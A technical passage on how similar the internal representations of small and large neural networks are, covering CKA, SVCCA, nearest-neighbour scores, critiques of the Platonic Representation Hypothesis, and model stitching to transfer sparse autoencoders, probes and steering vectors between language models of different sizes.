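In the planted-task experiments, researchers looked for particular features in models of different sizes. An older approach is to compute a single number for how similar two models' activations are, without identifying individual features. This requires no SAE and works for models of any width, so researchers can compare hundreds of models at once.

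Running both models on the same $n$ inputs, such as texts, gives two tables of activations, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input, in the same order, and one column per dimension. In the formulas below, each column has had its average subtracted.

### Three measures of similarity

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one direction in each model such that the activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower model runs out of dimensions. SVCCA, a version from 2017, first discards the directions along which each model's activations vary least. If $r$ pairs remain, with correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_r$, the score is their average:

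$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i .$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), from 2019, is high when pairs of texts that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the dimensions of one model vary together with those of the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

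The third measure, mutual nearest neighbours, uses only lists of neighbours. For each text $i$, let $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ be the $k$ texts whose activations are closest to it in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

All three measures are unaffected by rotation, since single coordinates have no fixed meaning, but they respond differently to stretching. If every activation is doubled along the "French" direction only, CCA stays the same, because no invertible linear change of coordinates affects it. CKA changes, because it is unaffected only by shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling. The neighbour lists may also change, since French texts have moved away from the rest, but they stay the same under any distortion that preserves each text's neighbours. Yao,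 Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that SVCCA is sensitive to stretching even though CCA isn't, because stretching can change which directions SVCCA's first step discards.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), an early study of network size, varied the width and depth of vision networks. Networks that were large relative to their training set developed a "block structure", a long run of layers with nearly the same representation. Layers outside the block were often similar across widths and depths, but the block was unique to each network. The study traced the block to a single dominant direction of variation that successive layers preserve. Two blocks could therefore look different because of one direction, even if the networks shared many weaker features.

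*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that models converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they become more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things; here, the shadows are images and text.

Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by their performance on a range of visual tasks, then measured how much the models in each group overlapped in which images they placed as nearest neighbours. Models in the better-performing groups were more alike. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the captions to the language models and the images to the vision models. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models about which items were neighbours. Agreement still reached only 0.16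 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real difference.

One proposed explanation for why larger models' representations are more alike is that these models are more likely to reach the best one. Small models that can't reach it may each learn a different solution. This doesn't imply that small models' features are a subset of large models' features, because large models could become more alike by dropping features that belong to small models' makeshift solutions.

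### How width and depth inflate similarity

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) objected that unrelated models don't score zero on these measures, and that for some measures this chance score rises with model size.

Suppose two unrelated models of width $d$ have random activations, with variance 1 in every direction. In a finite sample, each dimension of one model still varies slightly with each dimension of the other by accident. The average squared covariance between two such dimensions is $1/(n-1)$, and there are $d^2$ pairs of dimensions, so the numerator of CKA, computed from covariances, is about $d^2/n$. With enough texts, the denominator is about $d$, which makes the chance score about $d/n$. With fewer texts, accidental covariances within each model add about $d^2/n$ to the denominator too, and the chance score is closer to

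$$\frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

For mutual nearest neighbours, the overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on width. Each list contains $k$ of the other $n-1$ texts, so a text on one list has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being on the other.

With 1,024 texts, two unrelated models as wide as the smallest Pythia (512) would have a CKA of about 0.33, and two as wide as the largest (5,120) would have a CKA of about 0.83. The neighbour score with $k = 10$ would be 0.01 in both cases. A researcher using CKA could therefore conclude that large models are far more alike than small ones, even if all the models were unrelated.

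Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average CKA over random pairings of the texts as $\sqrt{D_X D_Y}/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of texts and $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two models' effective dimensions. A model's effective dimension is $D = (\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along its principal directions. On 1,024 texts, two models with an effective dimension of 50 would score about 0.05 by chance, and two with 200 would score about 0.20.

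Comparisons between deeper models are also more likely to produce a high score by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 6-layer models have 36 pairs of layers, and two 36-layer models have 1,296. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 36 would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,296 about 3.3. The real effect is smaller because adjacent layers resemble each other.

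### The permutation correction and what survived it

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the rows of one table, so that each text in one model is paired with a random text in the other. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this hundreds of times and set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

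If the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, each shuffle must also pick its own best pair.

Continuing the Pythia example, suppose two small models have a CKA of 0.60 and two large ones have 0.90. If the thresholds are close to the average chance scores of 0.33 and 0.83, both corrected scores are about 0.4, so the apparent increase with size is due entirely to width.

The team then repeated the comparison of language and vision models on 204 pairs. The correction lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a version of CKA already designed to remove chance similarity fell from 0.65 to −0.01. SVCCA also lost its trend in a smaller test, even though its chance score hardly depends on width. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs remained more similar than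 chance on both kinds of measure, so the correction removed evidence of convergence with size but not all evidence of similarity.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs they represent as close together, but not on the overall arrangement of the inputs or the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

### Whether global structure also converges

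CKA and mutual nearest neighbours differ in two ways. CKA compares all the inputs at once, while the neighbour score considers only each input's surroundings. CKA also depends on numerical similarities, while the neighbour score depends only on which inputs are close. You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) that the second difference matters more.

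To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. A tree on $n$ inputs has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, with the same correction, this overlap generally rose with capability. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968.

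They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. When a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. As they made the requirement stricter, both scores rose less with model capability. On this evidence, models converge on the relations between inputs at both scales, but much less on the distances between them.

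However, the tree may not be a very global measure. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees, so the tree score mostly repeats a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but they couldn't establish that this agreement increased with model size.

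Shi and colleagues also questioned whether the correction had ruled out convergence in CKA. The threshold for a best-layer score depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. In three families of language models, the threshold grew with model size at least as fast as the raw score, and the correction removed or reversed the trend. In the fourth family, Pythia, the raw score grew faster, and the correction only lowered the score's correlation with size from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the corrected CKA still rose with size in all four families. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant.

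The neighbour results have weaknesses too. In the BLOOMZ family, neighbour overlap rose with model size when Shi and colleagues clipped the activations before normalizing them, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, both neighbour overlap and CKA fell with size. A few extreme activations may determine these trends.

The number of inputs also matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of image-text pairs from 1,024 to a million while keeping $k$ small, and the trend with capability became much weaker. This is partly because the ten nearest of a million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand, so models have to agree on finer distinctions to score as well. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) notes that scores stay stable if $k$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

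Shi and colleagues measured the effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. With $k = 10$, the median overlap between language and vision models fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest. This was a drop by a factor of 11, while the chance score fell by a factor of 64, so the overlap rose relative to chance. For pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seed, the overlap hardly fell. Two language models of the same size can therefore agree even on fine distinctions, which sets a high baseline for comparisons across sizes.

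### Universality in 162 vision models

If models converge as they grow, larger models should have more in common with other models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this in 162 vision models.

They ran each model on 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated how similar every pair of photographs was in the model's second-to-last layer. They then broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might have high weights for animals and another for red things. For every pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one and measured how closely the weights agreed, correcting for chance. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in all the other models. Scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54.

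A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its number of parameters ($r = 0.08$) or its accuracy on ImageNet (rank correlation of −0.04 across 101 models).

These results and those of Huh and colleagues could both be correct, because the two teams measured different things. Huh and colleagues compared strong models with each other, while Mahner and colleagues averaged each model's agreement with all 161 others. If only ten models were strong enough to have converged, each one's close agreement with the other nine would barely raise its average.

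The mixture of models could also hide an effect of size. The 162 models included 25 with the same architecture, each trained on a different visual task. Groups of these models had average universality between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole collection. Training can therefore change universality a great deal while size stays the same. A correlation across such a varied collection is a weak test of what happens when only a model's size changes.

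Fifty dimensions is also a coarse resolution. It might capture "animal" in every model but miss the finer distinctions that only large models make. So even without a correlation, small and large models could share broad categories while the large ones add detail, but this result doesn't show that the large ones keep all the detail of the small ones.

Mahner and colleagues also asked people to look at the photographs with the highest weights in a sample of the dimensions. The raters found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. This is encouraging for interpretability because the features that people can recognize in a small model may be the ones most likely to recur in other models. But the less universal dimensions contributed just as much to a model's similarity structure. Some may only look specific to one model because one-to-one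 matching pairs them with poor matches, as in Li and colleagues' example of six filters and five.

### High scores with missing features

Most of the evidence on convergence compares language models with vision models. If a large Pythia model's representations match a vision model's better than a small Pythia's do, the large model may have kept all the small model's features or dropped some of them. Comparing the two Pythia models directly would be more relevant, but a similarity score would still be weak evidence of whether the large model has all the small one's features.

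CKA gives the most weight to the features with the highest variance. Suppose that each feature has its own perpendicular direction, varies independently of the others, and has the same variance $v_i$ in every model that has it. CKA is then

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{shared}} v_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{\text{small}} v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{\text{large}} v_i^2}}.$$

Suppose the small and the large model each have 100 features, one with variance 100 and 99 with variance 1. If they share only the first, CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.99, although the large model lacks 99 of the small model's 100 features. If instead the small model has ten features with variance 1, and the large model has those ten and 90 others with variance 1, CKA is only $10/\sqrt{10\times100}$, or 0.32, although the large model has all of the small model's features.

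Mutual nearest neighbours would do better in the first example, because the 99 weak features together have a large effect on distances. But a single weak feature has almost no effect on distances, so losing it would barely change the score. Rare features are even harder to detect, because a feature that is active in one text out of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,024. According to the theories of scaling, rare features are the most likely to differ between small and large models.

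Although all these measures are symmetric, CCA comes close to testing inclusion because it finds as many pairs of directions as the narrower model has dimensions. If every correlation is 1, every direction in the narrower model is a linear function of the wider model's activations, which is linear inclusion. But the average correlation can hide missing directions. If 507 of the 512 correlations between Pythia-70M and a larger model were 1 and the other five were 0, the average would still be 0.99. SVCCA can miss even more because it discards low-variance directions before computing the correlations.

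CCA also needs many more texts than dimensions. Yao and colleagues note that measures unaffected by invertible linear transformations can't distinguish two models once both have at least as many dimensions as there are texts. With 1,024 texts and 5,120 dimensions, a linear map can usually reproduce any set of values on those texts, so CCA finds perfect correlations even between unrelated models. Testing the map on new texts detects this problem, because a map that fits only by chance will fail there.

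## Linear maps between small and large language models

A researcher can test linear inclusion by fitting a linear map from the large model's activations to the small model's and checking its predictions on new text. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) reports this test on two language models that differ only in width. The larger has 1.4 billion parameters and a width of 2,048, and the smaller has 410 million and a width of 1,024. The map predicted 84% of the variance in the small model's pooled activations, averaged over layers. A map restricted to rotation and one overall rescaling still predicted 72%, so a change of coordinates accounts for most of the relationship between the two models.

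The 16% that the map missed could be noise that the small model never uses, or it could include hundreds of rare features with little variance each. Model stitching gives a better idea of whether the missing part matters, because it measures the effect on a model's output. One model processes the input up to a middle layer, a simple learned map (the stitch) converts its activations into a second model's space, and the second model's remaining layers finish the computation.

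### Stitching image classifiers

The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They joined the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another, AlexNet, and trained only the linear map between them. They found that early layers were interchangeable, while later ones depended more on the task. AlexNet alone misclassified 43% of the test images, and the joined networks misclassified over 99% without a map. With a map, replacing AlexNet's first layer with that of another network trained on the same images left the error at 43%, and replacing the first five layers raised it to 50%. When the replacement layers came from a network trained to recognize places instead of objects, replacing one layer again did not increase the error, but replacing five raised it to 65%.

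Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to ask which of two networks has the better representation. If network $B$ supplies the early layers and network $A$ the late ones, the stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{Loss}\big(A_{\text{late}}\circ s\circ B_{\text{early}}\big) - \mathrm{Loss}(A),$$

where $s$ can be any map from a simple class, such as the linear ones. A negative penalty means that $A$'s late layers do better with $B$'s early layers than with their own. Unlike CKA, the stitching penalty depends on which network comes first, so it can detect a one-sided relationship such as inclusion.

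Bansal and colleagues trained networks of quarter, standard and double width on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used a linear map to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but early layers from a narrower network did not improve a wider one. Similarly, early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved one trained on 10,000. The team noted that no theory guaranteed this, because better networks could have learned features that weaker ones can't use. To check that the map alone didn't explain the results, they also tried early layers from an untrained network, and the combined network performed poorly.

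The result on width fits the inclusion hypothesis, since the wide network contained all the information the narrow network's late layers needed. However, those layers only had to sort photographs into ten classes, and a wide network can provide enough information for that without sharing many features with the narrow one.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, took this objection to an extreme. They successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. To see how this could work, suppose the first stage turns every photograph into one of ten points, depending only on its class. A linear map with an offset can send these points to any ten targets, unless the points lie in an unusual arrangement. Training can therefore find a map that sends each point to a typical activation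 for its class, and the classifier's late layers then give the right answer. The two networks need to share only the ten classes. An untrained network doesn't separate the classes so neatly, which may be why the control used by Bansal and colleagues didn't reveal the problem.

A stitch trained to reproduce the second network's activations would have a harder task, because it would also have to reproduce the differences between photographs of the same class. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that such training can be too strict, since it penalizes errors in directions that the late layers ignore, while training on outputs can be too lenient. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that two networks have similar features if the stitch was trained on activations, but a bad result is weaker evidence that their features differ.

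### Stitching language models of different sizes

Stitching also works to some extent on language models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found that affine maps (linear maps with an offset) between the final layers of independently trained models preserved performance on classification and sometimes on text generation. The main work on models of different sizes, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), studied three pairs: Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

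For each pair, they trained two affine maps. The up map $U$ takes the small model's activations $\mathbf{x}_S$ into the large model's space, and the down map $D$ takes the large model's activations $\mathbf{x}_L$ into the small model's:

$$U(\mathbf{x}_S) = M_\uparrow\mathbf{x}_S + \mathbf{t}_\uparrow, \qquad D(\mathbf{x}_L) = M_\downarrow\mathbf{x}_L + \mathbf{t}_\downarrow .$$

They chose a layer in the small model and used SVCCA to find the most similar layer in the large one. They then trained both maps together on 180,000 web texts to minimize

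$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathrm{MSE}\big(U(\mathbf{x}_S),\mathbf{x}_L\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(D(\mathbf{x}_L),\mathbf{x}_S\big)\\ &+ \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(D(U(\mathbf{x}_S)),\mathbf{x}_S\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(U(D(\mathbf{x}_L)),\mathbf{x}_L\big),\end{aligned}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms train each map to reproduce the other model's activations on the same token. The last two train the maps to undo each other, and Chen and colleagues gave them equal weight ($\alpha = 1$). The loss on the next token doesn't appear in the formula, so the maps can't learn to pass on only what produces the right output, as they could in the image experiments.

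The table shows the next-token loss on new text. Each percentage is relative to the normal loss of the model that finishes the computation.

| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small into large | 3.99 (+27%) | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.28 (+39%) |
| Large into small | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |
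| Small to large and back | 3.62 (under +1%) | 3.07 (under +1%) | 2.53 (under +1%) |
| Large to small and back | 3.29 (+4.7%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

### What the stitching losses say about inclusion

The difference between the two directions is largest for Gemma 2. Starting in the 2-billion-parameter model and finishing in the 9-billion one raises the loss by 39%, while the opposite order raises it by 8.3%. The 39% reflects what the small model doesn't supply to the large one, and it could be just as high if the large model had dropped some of the small model's features. It therefore doesn't show that the large model contains all of the small one's features.

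Part of the increase also comes from the small model being worse at predicting text. The stitch from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium has a loss of 3.08, and GPT-2 small alone has a loss of 3.07, so the stitch itself added almost none of the 11% increase. In the other two pairs, stitching into the large model gave a higher loss than using the small model alone. The difference in width is one possible reason. The up map for Gemma 2 starts from 2,304 numbers, so its outputs vary along at most 2,304 of the large model's 3,584 dimensions. Along the remaining directions, the large model's later layers receive the same value for every token.

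The stitch from large to small tests whether the large model's features include the small model's. It uses a linear map to convert the large model's activations into inputs for the small model's later layers. If the map reproduced the small model's activations exactly, the loss would equal the small model's own. Instead, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 19% for Gemma 2, 24% for GPT-2 and 46% for Pythia. The small models' later layers evidently use something in those activations that the maps didn't reproduce.

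The large models may lack these features, but there are other explanations. A large model could encode a feature in a way that no linear map can recover, or at a different layer from the one SVCCA selected. The map could also have missed an available feature because squared error gives little weight to features with low variance, even if later layers depend on them heavily. Stitching two models of the same size with different random seeds would show how much loss to expect when size isn't a factor, but the models in all three pairs differ in size.

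The round trip from the small model to the large one and back raises the loss by less than 1% in every pair. This shows that the large model has room for everything in the small one, but it is little evidence about the large model's features. The large model computes nothing in this test, because the activations are mapped into its space and straight back out. One map could copy the 512 numbers of Pythia-70M into 512 of the larger model's dimensions, and the other could copy them back exactly, whatever features the larger model had. Chen and colleagues also trained the maps to undo each other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) avoids building in this agreement by fitting the two maps separately.

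The round trip from large to small and back is harder because it compresses the large model's activations into fewer dimensions. GPT-2 medium lost little, and the larger Gemma 2 model lost more. A small loss means that most of what the large model's later layers depend on fits into the small model's width, but it doesn't show that the small model uses those dimensions for the same features.

### Transferring a sparse autoencoder

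Chen and colleagues also used the maps to move an SAE from the small model to the large one. The transferred SAE maps the large model's activations down, applies the small model's SAE, and maps the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, these three steps are equivalent to a single SAE with different weights. In the original SAE, latent $i$ has strength $\sigma(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$, where $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero, and the reconstruction is the usual weighted sum of the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ plus an offset $\mathbf{b}$. Replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with $M_\downarrow\mathbf{x}_L + \mathbf{t}_\downarrow$ and applying the up map to the reconstruction gives

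$$\mathbf{w}_i' = M_\downarrow^\top\mathbf{w}_i, \quad c_i' = c_i + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_\downarrow, \quad \mathbf{d}_i' = M_\uparrow\mathbf{d}_i, \quad \mathbf{b}' = M_\uparrow\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{t}_\uparrow .$$

Each latent therefore has a counterpart in the large model, with new directions for detecting it ($\mathbf{w}_i'$) and writing it ($\mathbf{d}_i'$). The two matrices change the directions, and the offsets change only the constants.

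All the new writing directions lie in a subspace whose dimension is at most the small model's width, because each is $M_\uparrow$ times a vector from the small model. The same is true of the detecting directions, so the larger Gemma 2 model's activations can change along at least 1,280 dimensions without affecting any transferred latent. If the model represents the difference between French prose and French verse only in those dimensions, the transferred SAE can't detect it, however many latents it has.

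Without further training, the transferred SAEs worked much better than random ones but much worse than SAEs trained on the large models. They left 52% of the variance unexplained in Pythia-160M, 39% in GPT-2 medium and 42% in the larger Gemma 2 model. Before transfer, the SAEs had left 17%, 11% and 21% unexplained in the corresponding small models. These figures don't measure the share of features that failed to transfer, because even if every feature of the small model carried over perfectly, the SAE would still miss everything the large model adds.

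The transferred SAE was a good starting point for training a new one. On Pythia-160M, SAEs that started from it needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than SAEs that started from random weights. This figure includes the computation used to train the stitch, which is only about 1% of that needed for a full SAE training run. The latents also rotated less during training than randomly initialized ones, which suggests that many were already close to useful directions in the larger model.

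Stitching saves compute overall only if the small model's SAE already exists or is needed anyway. The team estimates that a full run takes $8.2\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations for the Pythia-70M SAE and $1.2\times10^{17}$ for the Pythia-160M SAE. Halving the Pythia-160M run would save $6\times10^{16}$ operations, which is less than the number needed for the Pythia-70M run. For small dictionaries, the stitch itself can use more compute than it saves.

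The abstract of the conference version, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), puts the reduction in SAE training compute at 50% and describes the representation spaces of small and large models as highly similar. The faster training supports some similarity, but the large model's space could be similar enough to speed up SAE training and still lack some of the small model's features.

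### Transferring probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a known concept from a model's activations. If a probe trained on the small model also works on the large model's activations after the down map transforms them, then the large model represents the concept in a form that the map preserves. This tests linear inclusion one concept at a time.

Chen and colleagues tested probes on the Pythia pair using eight classification datasets. One kind of probe used the whole activation vector. When they trained it on Pythia-70M and applied it without adjustment to mapped activations from Pythia-160M, it was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M. The map was trained without the concept labels.

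The other kind of probe used between 1 and 50 SAE latents, those whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples. Without retraining, these probes beat randomly chosen latents on most datasets but did poorly at identifying programming and human languages. After retraining on the same transferred latents, the probe nearly matched the accuracy of latents from Pythia-160M's own SAE. In those two cases, the transferred latents contained the information, but the old probe no longer combined them correctly.

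### Transferring steering vectors

Probes show whether information is present but not whether the large model uses it. A better test of functional inclusion is to add a direction to the model's activations and observe how its output changes. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that linear maps can carry these directions, called steering vectors, from small models to large ones.

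Chen and colleagues tried to make the two Gemma 2 models answer English prompts in another language. For each of 20 European languages, they computed the difference between a model's average activation on text in that language and on English text. As the model wrote its answer, they set its activation along this direction to the target language's average. To transfer a direction to the other model, they multiplied it by the matrix of the up or down map and measured the target language's average again in that model. They left out the map's offset, which cancels when one activation is subtracted from another.

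The table shows, for six of the languages, the share of 163 prompts that the models answered in the target language. Without steering, this share was at most 1%.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
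| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

For German, the small model's vector steers the large model almost as well as the large model's own vector, so the matched directions have nearly the same effect on the output.

A failed transfer is weak evidence that the large model lacks a feature. Each model has a direction that makes it write Czech on about half of the prompts, but neither direction works after being mapped to the other model. A researcher who had only the transferred vectors might conclude that the large model lacks the small model's Czech feature, when in fact the map fails to connect the two directions. Greek is a similar case. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the mostly English collection on which the team trained the maps. With little Czech in that collection, training did little to make the maps preserve whatever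 distinguishes the language.

The French result needs a different explanation, because the transferred vector did far better than the large model's own. For nine languages, including French, Italian and Portuguese, the 9-billion-parameter model's own vector worked on at most 9% of prompts. Something probably went wrong with these vectors. It seems unlikely that the model lacks a usable direction for such common languages, especially since vectors from the smaller model work for several of them.

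This also affects the paper's summary of the results, which divides each transferred vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector and caps the ratio at 1. The ratios cluster near 0 and 1, and Chen and colleagues conclude that transfer works well for some languages and badly for others. The raw percentages support this, but some of the ratios mean little. For example, Romanian gets the maximum score for transfer into the large model because the transferred vector succeeded on only 1% of prompts and the model's own vector on none.

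Vectors for following other instructions, such as writing in capital letters, transferred less well, particularly from small models to large ones. The team computed these vectors from the last token of a chat prompt, just after special markers that rarely occur on ordinary web pages. The team suspects the maps couldn't reproduce the activations at that token because the markers were missing from the maps' training data.

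*VERS* (2026) transferred a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to much larger models than earlier work had used, up to 235 billion parameters. The direction shortened answers and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt in every larger Qwen3 model tested, although the steering strength had to be adjusted for each one. *VERS* also tried to transfer a tool that describes the small model's activations in words and then reconstructs them from the description. The tool explained 63% of the variance in the 1.7-billion model, but only 33% to 39% in models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. As with the Gemma 2 models, a direction can remain useful after mapping even when the mapping loses much of the rest of the activation.

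### Which kinds of features transfer

To find out which latents transfer well, Chen and colleagues estimated how much each one contributes to predicting the correct next token. They multiplied the latent's activation by its direct effect on that token's score. They did this in the small model and in the large model after the transfer, then correlated the two sets of values across many tokens. A correlation near 1 means the latent helps with the same predictions in both models. This method ignores effects that pass through later layers.

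They then divided the latents into structural and semantic ones. For each sentence in a sample, another language model wrote versions with the same grammar but unrelated content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent for the last comma in a list would fire on both sentences, and they called such latents structural. They called all others semantic, including any that fired on fruit but not on animals.

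Structural latents transferred fairly consistently in GPT-2, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Pythia and Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the basic mechanisms for handling language stay much the same, which would fit refinement.

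Frequency could also explain the pattern. Chen and colleagues note that structural latents tend to fire more often, so training the maps on squared error favors preserving them. Rare semantic latents may have transferred badly for the same reason as Czech. Comparing structural and semantic latents that fire equally often would help separate the two explanations. The classification is also rough. For example, a latent for the word "But" counts as structural because the rewritten sentences keep that word.

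A few latents have known functions, which allows a more specific test of transfer. Entropy features, for example, affect how confident a prediction is more than which token it favours. Their vectors are unusually large and point in directions that the model's output matrix greatly shrinks. Chen and colleagues found two entropy features in GPT-2 small, and both kept these properties when transferred to GPT-2 medium. These properties describe only the vectors, so a more direct test of whether the latents do the same job in both models would be to change their strength and measure the model's confidence.

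The team did intervene on another latent, an attention-deactivation feature. Attention heads move information between tokens, and they often attend to the marker at the start of a text when there is no useful information to move. An attention-deactivation feature pushes a head into this idle state. In GPT-2 small, removing one such latent's contribution to a head reduced the head's attention to the starting marker. After transferring the latent to GPT-2 medium, the team found a head there that responded in the same way. GPT-2 medium has more than 200 heads after the stitched layer, so finding one that responds is less convincing than predicting which one would. The transferred latent also had the opposite effect on a different head, making it more active, and Chen and colleagues couldn't explain why.

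## Matching features found separately in each model

Chen and colleagues moved one model's SAE into another model through a learned map. Researchers can instead train an SAE on each model separately and then look for latents that correspond. They can't directly compare directions across the two models, but they can run both models on the same text and check whether two latents fire on the same tokens.

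### Correlating activations

Let $f_i(t)$ be the strength of latent $i$ in the small model on token $t$, and let $g_j(t)$ be the strength of latent $j$ in the large one. Their correlation over a sample of text is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \big(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\big)\big(g_j(t)-\bar g_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(g_j(t)-\bar g_j\big)^2}}, \qquad m_i = \max_j r_{ij},$$

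where the bars stand for averages and $m_i$ is the correlation of latent $i$ with its best match. The calculation only works if both models split text into the same tokens, which is one reason researchers compare models within a family.

The table gives invented correlations between four latents of a small model (rows) and five of a large one (columns).

| | French prose | French verse | Code | Strong emotion | Digits |
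|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Code | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Anger | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Grief | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

If a correlation of at least 0.7 counts as a match, many-to-one matching produces matches for all four of the small model's latents, because "anger" and "grief" can both pair with "strong emotion". One-to-one matching uses each partner only once, so "anger" pairs with "strong emotion", "grief" pairs with "French verse" at a correlation of 0.06, and only three of the four latents match. Neither result describes the situation well, because the large model's dictionary merges two things that the small model's dictionary keeps separate.

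Starting from the large model instead, "French verse" and "digits" have no match, so the share is three out of five. For inclusion, the relevant share is the small model's:

$$C(S\to L) = \frac{\text{number of latents } i \text{ with } m_i \ge \theta}{\text{number of latents in the small model's dictionary}},$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold for a match.

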